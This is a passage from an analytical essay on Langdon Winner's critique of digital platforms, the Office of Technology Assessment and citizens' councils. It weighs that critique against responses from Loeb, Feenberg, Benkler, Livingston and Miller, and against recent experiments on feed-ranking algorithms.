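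This is a little unfair to Zuboff, who had published an article on surveillance capitalism, "Big Other", in 2015, though Winner could reply that 2015 was already late. His own career is a better objection to his complaint. He had warned about data banks and digital footprints in the 1980s, in good time, and the companies grew anyway. An early warning evidently does little good unless some institution has a duty to listen to it, and most of the lecture is about such an institution.

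### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1969 the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering published reports that called for systematic study of new technologies before their effects took hold. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to provide advice based on such study. With a small staff and a modest budget, it supported hundreds of studies on computing, energy, transport and other subjects over the next two decades.

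Winner did not idealise the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose approach he found conventional and technocratic. He belonged to Richard Sclove's Loka Institute, a small group that tried to supplement the OTA's work with forums for ordinary citizens. Proposals to open the OTA to non-experts never got far. Winner mourned the office in print only after it had closed. Bennett points out in a response to the lecture that Winner had attacked the technology assessment movement as early as 1972, the year the office began.

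Winner remembered spending a day at an OTA meeting in Washington on the privacy of data in government and corporate mainframes. The experts sat around an inner rectangle of tables, and observers, many of them from business firms, sat in an outer rectangle of chairs. As he recalled, the observers generally felt that technology assessment was fine as long as Congress did not interfere with the plans of profit-making companies.

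After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, the new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, moved almost at once to end the OTA's funding. Winner called this "a little tremor" before later earthquakes. He counted the dominance of the platforms and the Trump administration's refusal to listen to experts on Covid-19 among them. He thought Gingrich and his supporters wanted to destroy the example the office set, because it had little actual influence.

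If the OTA was "never especially consequential", its survival would probably not have stopped Google or Facebook. Winner noted that several European countries had kept similar offices, and suggested that social democracy gave them firmer support. Europeans use the same American platforms, but an office in Europe could hardly have prevented companies from forming in California, so the comparison neither refutes nor much supports his case. The abolition is more convincing as a sign that Congress no longer wanted to be told what a technology might do than as an explanation for the platforms' rise.

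Winner proposed that the Democratic Party revive the OTA and attach a citizens' council to it in each of the 435 congressional districts. The members, perhaps chosen at random, would research present and future technologies and organise public debates about them. By his count in 2005, more than nine in ten of those districts had no competitive election, so the councils would give many people a political role that their vote did not. *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics* (Schraube, 2021) treats such citizens' panels as integral to Winner's theory. If a technology works like a law, people should debate it while its makers are still designing it.

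Bennett traces the plan to Winner's teacher Sheldon Wolin, who thought that modern institutions replace a more vital kind of self-government with hierarchy and expertise. Wolin called this self-government "fugitive democracy", and Bennett sees the councils as an attempt to make a place for it within the state. Wolin's idea also suggests how the attempt could fail, since a council that answers to Congress might become as tame as the old OTA.

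A bigger difficulty is that Winner's remedy does not match his complaint. He accuses Google, Amazon and Facebook of monopoly, but in the lecture he does not ask anyone to break them up or regulate them. He proposes councils that can study and debate. These might have been useful in 1998, when parts of the internet's development were still undecided. In 2020 they would have faced established companies with billions of users, a situation he criticises Zuboff for describing too late. Winner admits that the councils would not end oligarchy by themselves, and hopes only that they might "help awaken a sense that there are fruitful alternatives".

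### The postscript and the week unplugged

A year later, in the postscript of July 2021, Winner wrote that his hopes seemed "more remote than ever", even though Joe Biden had won the presidency and was preparing what Winner considered sensible proposals on energy and climate. He thought the Republican Party had drifted into a "deranged zone" in which negotiation was impossible. He blamed much of this on social media, which he said fostered conspiracy theories and hostility to science.

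This creates a problem for his plan. Councils chosen at random would include many people who had spent years in the online world he describes, and they would have to deliberate with neighbours they had learned to despise. Winner's 2005 remarks about neighbours suggest he might say that meeting in person is the best treatment, but he did not return to the councils in the postscript. The announcement of a lecture he gave for the Tech Policy Lab after winning the prize describes a public that has learned to celebrate "whatever flows from the Silicon Valley pipeline". It leaves the revival of technology assessment as an open question.

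Winner also had a smaller remedy that needed no act of Congress. Epistemological luddism, an idea from his first book, means unplugging a technology for a short time to learn how life depends on it. Nordmann (2021), in *Epistemological Luddism*, quotes Winner's account of using it in teaching. Winner asked students to pick a technology they relied on every day, disconnect from it for one week, and write down what happened for the class to discuss. He meant this as a modest first test for anyone who planned to rebuild all of technological society.

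Nordmann stresses that the exercise has nothing to do with smashing machines or going back to nature. He also thinks it supplies something the councils lack, because taking part in a public debate doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. People who have never been without a platform may find it hard to say what it does to them.

For a digital platform, though, one person's week away is an imperfect experiment. A student who leaves Facebook will find out which friends and events are hard to reach without it, but everyone else is still there making plans. The student learns what it is like to be left out, not how people would manage if the platform were gone. Winner had seen the same difficulty with television in 1986. His description of the experiment in the interview suits the problem better, because he says that "you and I" will disconnect. A whole class or a small town that left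 a platform together for a month would learn much more than a student who left by themselves.

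## How reviewers and critics responded

The 2020 edition drew very little comment. Zachary Loeb's essay in *boundary 2 online* appears to be the only full review. The praise on the publisher's page for the new edition is for the old one. The *New York Times Book Review* quotation is labeled "on the previous edition", and the historian David Noble, also quoted there, died in 2010. The most serious challenges to Winner's case against the platforms come from people writing about something else.

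### Loeb's review

Loeb, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania working on the history of technological doom-saying, starts with Facebook's bad reputation. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised $300 million to help run the American elections during the pandemic. Many people scoffed, because Facebook had profited while misinformation about the virus spread on its pages. Loeb detects a sense of betrayal in the scorn. Journalists and scholars who had once believed Facebook's promises were now asking who could have seen this coming. He answers that Winner "was warning about Facebook before there was a Facebook to warn about".

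Loeb first supports this with Winner's 1986 remark that technologies reshape the activities they assist. That is a bit generous, because the remark is as true of cars and telephones as of Facebook, so no one could have used it to predict what would go wrong with a social network in particular. Loeb also uses Winner's forecasts about computers in "Mythinformation", which are better evidence.

Loeb thought the book "absolutely deserves" its second edition because people still need to ask what kind of society they are building. He found that Winner neither boasted about having been right nor complained that nobody had listened. He also liked the timing, because former enthusiasts were starting to call themselves sceptics and the reissue could remind them that some people had been wary from the beginning.

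Loeb thinks the opening chapters have lasted best because Winner treats politics and technology so broadly there. The chapter on appropriate technology, which described an experiment that had recently failed, now reads more like an account of a "historical curio". Loeb finds it odd that the chapter on nature barely mentions climate change. Winner's complaint that philosophers neglect technology is also out of date, because many have since written about it, often citing him. "Mythinformation" has aged more usefully, as a record of how a critic saw the computer revolution while it was happening.

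Loeb excuses these gaps by saying that Winner couldn't see the future. That is only partly true of climate change, because the National Academy of Sciences had published an assessment of carbon dioxide and warming in 1979. Loeb may also undervalue the older material on reform. He notes that some of the people Winner described hoped microcomputers and geodesic domes would spare them political organising. Early internet enthusiasts had much the same hope, so this material is relevant to the new chapter.

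Loeb's one real objection in the review concerns democracy. He admires Winner's stubborn commitment to it but finds him "rather romantic" about New England town meetings and face-to-face encounters. He asks whether everyone at such a meeting can take part equally, and what sorts of people it favours. He imagines Winner replying that people should then create technologies to deal with these problems. This would raise the question of whether computers and the internet are such technologies, which Loeb does not try to settle.

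### The responses to the Bernal lecture

In 2021 the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society* published several responses to Winner's prize lecture. Bennett, Nordmann and Schraube discuss his work as a whole, but none reviews the 2020 edition. Schraube cites it, but only for passages from the old chapters. All three admire Winner, and Schraube has been his close friend since 1998.

Bennett, Nordmann and Schraube admire different things. Bennett treats the revival of the OTA as a practical proposal and thought the moment was right because President Biden had just chosen Alondra Nelson, a leading STS scholar, for a senior post in the White House science office. Nordmann thinks Winner offers "small occasions and modest tests" that might wake people up, rather than grand designs. Schraube is most interested in the effects of technologies that their makers did not intend. He considers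 these even more important politically than the intended effects, because nobody has properly imagined them. This emphasis suits the platforms well, since their makers presumably did not plan to produce toxic discourse.

### Town meetings and online publics

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology at Simon Fraser University, has defended the kind of online public life that Winner distrusts. In *Online Community and Democracy* (2017), he was answering other critics whose complaint was similar to Winner's. These critics, including the philosopher Albert Borgmann, held that people who never meet cannot take one another seriously enough to form a community.

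Feenberg's best example comes from the early 1990s, when he studied online groups of people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nervous system. On Prodigy, a commercial network, dozens of patients and carers exchanged news and comfort while about 500 people read along. They then drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the health organisation that lobbied for them. Among other things, they wanted researchers to test combinations of drugs, and to compare new treatments with the records of earlier patients so that nobody in a trial would have to take a placebo.

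A town meeting could not have done this, because few towns have enough ALS patients to form a group. Feenberg takes this point from the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw in the 1920s that modern industry affects scattered people who cannot recognise one another as a public. Dewey still thought real deliberation had to be local, but Feenberg thinks the internet has removed this limit. The telephone connected two people and broadcasting reached a mass audience, but no technology before computer networks let a small group hold a conversation at a distance.

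This is a strong argument against making the town meeting the standard, and Winner has reason to accept it because he holds that technical systems govern people much as laws do. If so, the people under one system ought to be able to deliberate together, even when they live a thousand miles apart.

Winner and Feenberg also disagree about the cause of public passivity. According to the Tech Policy Lab's announcement of Winner's 2021 lecture, decades of enthusiasm for digital devices have left society "largely passive" about how new technologies are shaped. Feenberg blames constant exposure to broadcasting and believes that online groups have begun to reverse the passivity. He gives examples of users pressuring experts and companies in medicine, software and video games, but concedes that the effects were still small enough to ignore.

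Feenberg is less convincing about bad behaviour online. "Not technology but character determines behavior online," he writes, citing surveys in several countries which found that internet users' ethical assumptions were close to their everyday ones. But surveys of what people think is right don't measure what they post. His claim also fits badly with his own theory that the internet's social meaning is inseparable from its technical design. It sounds like the old argument that a knife is neutral because it can be used well or badly, which Winner rejected in his first chapter.

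In 1986 Winner wrote that democratic politics depends on "people's willingness to act together in pursuit of their common ends". The ALS patients clearly passed this test, which doesn't mention meeting in person. But in 2005 he asked whether more people now influence important decisions. The patients could only present their list, and Feenberg does not report that it changed any trial.

The other reply is that the patients shared an interest from the start, whereas a town has to settle matters between people who want different things. Feenberg answers that practically nobody deals only with like-minded people. This is true, but people who disagree with a colleague or a cousin seldom have to reach a joint decision with them.

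Winner and Feenberg disagree less than this suggests. In 2005, Winner granted that the hope of reviving democracy through the internet was "at least superficially plausible", unlike earlier hopes for nuclear power. Feenberg defended the internet only conditionally. He saw a struggle between a community model and a consumption model, and he thought community could win only if people could start new forms of association without going through commercial gatekeepers. Facebook and Google are such gatekeepers, so if Winner is right about their dominance, one of Feenberg's conditions has largely failed.

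In January 2017, Feenberg asked his readers to "give it ten more years". That time is nearly up. The internet has certainly made a difference, as he predicted, but whether it has made people better able to govern themselves is much less clear.

In the undated talk *The Internet in Question*, Feenberg compares social media to a busy pavement. Advertisers pay for a good position, as shopkeepers do, but the conversations belong to the people having them. The comparison works for a feed that shows every post in order, but not for one that a company ranks, because no landlord can decide which passers-by each person hears.

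In the same talk, Feenberg makes a better argument against the political theorist Jodi Dean, who thinks people online mistake taking part for having power. He asks for evidence that those who sign internet petitions would otherwise have protested in the streets. If Winner thinks the pseudopublic realm has displaced real public life, he needs such evidence too, and his 2005 figures on voting and civic life do not provide it.

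### Are the platforms to blame?

Another dispute is about causes. Critics have revived, in a more precise form, the old objection that Winner should study parties and elections instead of things. One of them is Yochai Benkler, whose praise of networks Winner had quoted in New Delhi.

Benkler (2020), in *A Political Economy of the Origins of Asymmetric Propaganda in American Media*, describes a study of four million political stories published between April 2015 and January 2018. In the opening part, *Epistemic Crisis*, he asks whether technology was responsible for the spread of falsehood in American politics. His team mapped which news sites linked to one another and which sites the same people shared on Twitter on the same day. Right-wing sites formed a separate cluster around Fox News and Breitbart. Nearly all the others, from the *Wall Street Journal* to left-wing activist sites, formed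 a single network centred on the large professional newsrooms.

Benkler argues that because both sides used the same technology, social media should have created an echo chamber on the left as well as the right, if it created them at all, but he found one only on the right. He adds that only about 8 per cent of voters on either side named Facebook as their main source of political news in 2016. Political polarisation also began before the internet and was more pronounced among people who used it least.

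Benkler puts most of the blame on older media and the politics behind them. In 1987 the federal regulator repealed the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to air opposing views. Rush Limbaugh's talk show went national the next year, and Fox News followed in 1996. They found a large audience of white conservative Christians who felt that established institutions despised them, and outrage became very profitable. Outlets that insisted on reporting unwelcome facts lost viewers to those that did not. He thinks that economic insecurity after the 2008 financial crisis then gave nationalist politicians an opportunity.

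Limbaugh and Fox had been broadcasting for years before Facebook existed, which is a serious problem for Winner's claim about the internet and authoritarian politics. Benkler clears social media of most of the blame, but older technologies still play a large part in his history. Satellites allowed a radio show to reach the whole country, and FM took the music audience away from AM stations, which then needed something else to broadcast. Regulators made many of the important decisions, including the 1996 relaxation of ownership rules that Winner had condemned in his 2005 essay. Winner could fairly say that Americans chose a communications system and got a form of politics with it.

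He also limits his verdict to the beliefs of millions of people. He accepts that the internet matters a great deal to small groups and to political organising. It helped the Movement for Black Lives change the debate about police shootings, and it helped white supremacists find one another.

Livingston and Miller (2024) write mainly about organisation in *Considering the Assumptions of the Technocentric Model of Democratic Flourishing and Decay*. They criticise the common story in which algorithms show people content they agree with, the content makes them more extreme, and democracy decays as a result. They doubt the psychology behind it. In 2010, for instance, Nyhan and Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction of a false belief about the Iraq war then held the belief more firmly. The effect disappeared when Wood and Porter later simplified the wording of the correction.

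Livingston and Miller also object to looking for the source of the problem in individual psychology. They borrow an analogy from Chater and Loewenstein, in which slum landlords blame their tenants' illnesses on poor hand-washing and everyone forgets about the housing conditions.

Winner is somewhat open to this objection. The programme note for his New Delhi talk, the India International Centre's *Beyond Techno-Narcissim* (2018), suggests that the erosion of democracy may begin "closer to home", in people's experience of selfhood online. This makes it more likely that the narcissists of his title are the users, a diagnosis that a platform company might welcome. But the note begins with monopoly and the power of oligarchies, and it places both the roots of the problem and possible remedies within large institutions. Winner was evidently making a claim about both institutions and individuals.

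Livingston and Miller replace the psychological story with an idea adapted from the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt. A conservative party close to the rich has to win votes from people who are not rich, so it campaigns on identity and depends on allies, such as churches, gun lobbies and friendly newspapers, which may pull it towards extremes. Livingston and Miller argue that a hashtag or a Facebook group can now become such an ally, and their main example is QAnon, the online conspiracy movement. Such a group has few formal roles or rules, so a party finds it hard to manage, and party leaders lose control of fundraising, candidates and the agenda.

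This account partly supports Winner, because it holds that platforms damage democracy by weakening an institution, whether or not they change many minds. It fits his other views less well. He expected computers to strengthen those who were already powerful, but here party leaders are losing control. Monopoly is not obviously to blame either. Livingston and Miller describe GiveSendGo, a Christian fundraising site that raised millions of dollars for the Proud Boys, a violent far-right group, and that sometimes took on causes the mainstream sites had refused. They support their model with cases like this one, which make it plausible but do not test it against Benkler's.

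### Two experiments on feeds

Randomised experiments can test part of the dispute, because researchers can change what people see on a platform and leave everything else as it was. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, with 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each participant to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

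About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table compares those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who kept the chronological one.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on |
|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | up 4.7 percentage points |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | up 5.5 points |
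| Holding a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | up 7.4 points |
| Party allegiance and hostility to the other party | no significant change |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations, and new users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. People who left that feed kept following the same accounts, so they still saw the activists' posts. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off could therefore miss the effects it has already had. However, the two groups had originally chosen different feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

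The result weakens Benkler's argument from symmetry. Democrats' views hardly changed, and the effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. If one technology can affect one side more than the other, a lopsided media system does not show that technology had little to do with it. The result does not affect Benkler's other evidence, and it cannot explain the 2016 election because it concerns a feed from 2023.

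*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranking social media posts differently could do some good. The researchers wrote a browser extension that changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, and recruited users between July and September 2024. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned two sevenths of them to a control group and divided the rest equally among five alternative ways of ranking posts. Changing the ranking could reduce polarisation without making the platforms less engaging. But many people dropped out, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so the result may not hold on phones. It also does not show that the platforms' own rankings had caused the polarisation.

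Together the experiments support Winner's older argument about artifacts better than his newer one about oligarchy. The order of posts in a feed has political effects and could be different, so in Winner's terms the ranking is a flexible feature and it matters who chooses it. At present the company does, so Stray and colleagues had to intercept posts on their way to the user's screen. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects they measured depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Control over the ranking is a kind of power, even if the owner never uses it deliberately.

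Neither experiment can show that platforms produce oligarchy or authoritarian government. Both compare people using different feeds in the same country, with the same platforms, parties and Fox News. Seven weeks is also a short time for a feed to change someone's party, let alone a country's constitution. To test Winner's claim about institutions, researchers would have to study institutions, for example whether legislators treat a company more leniently when it ranks the news their voters read.
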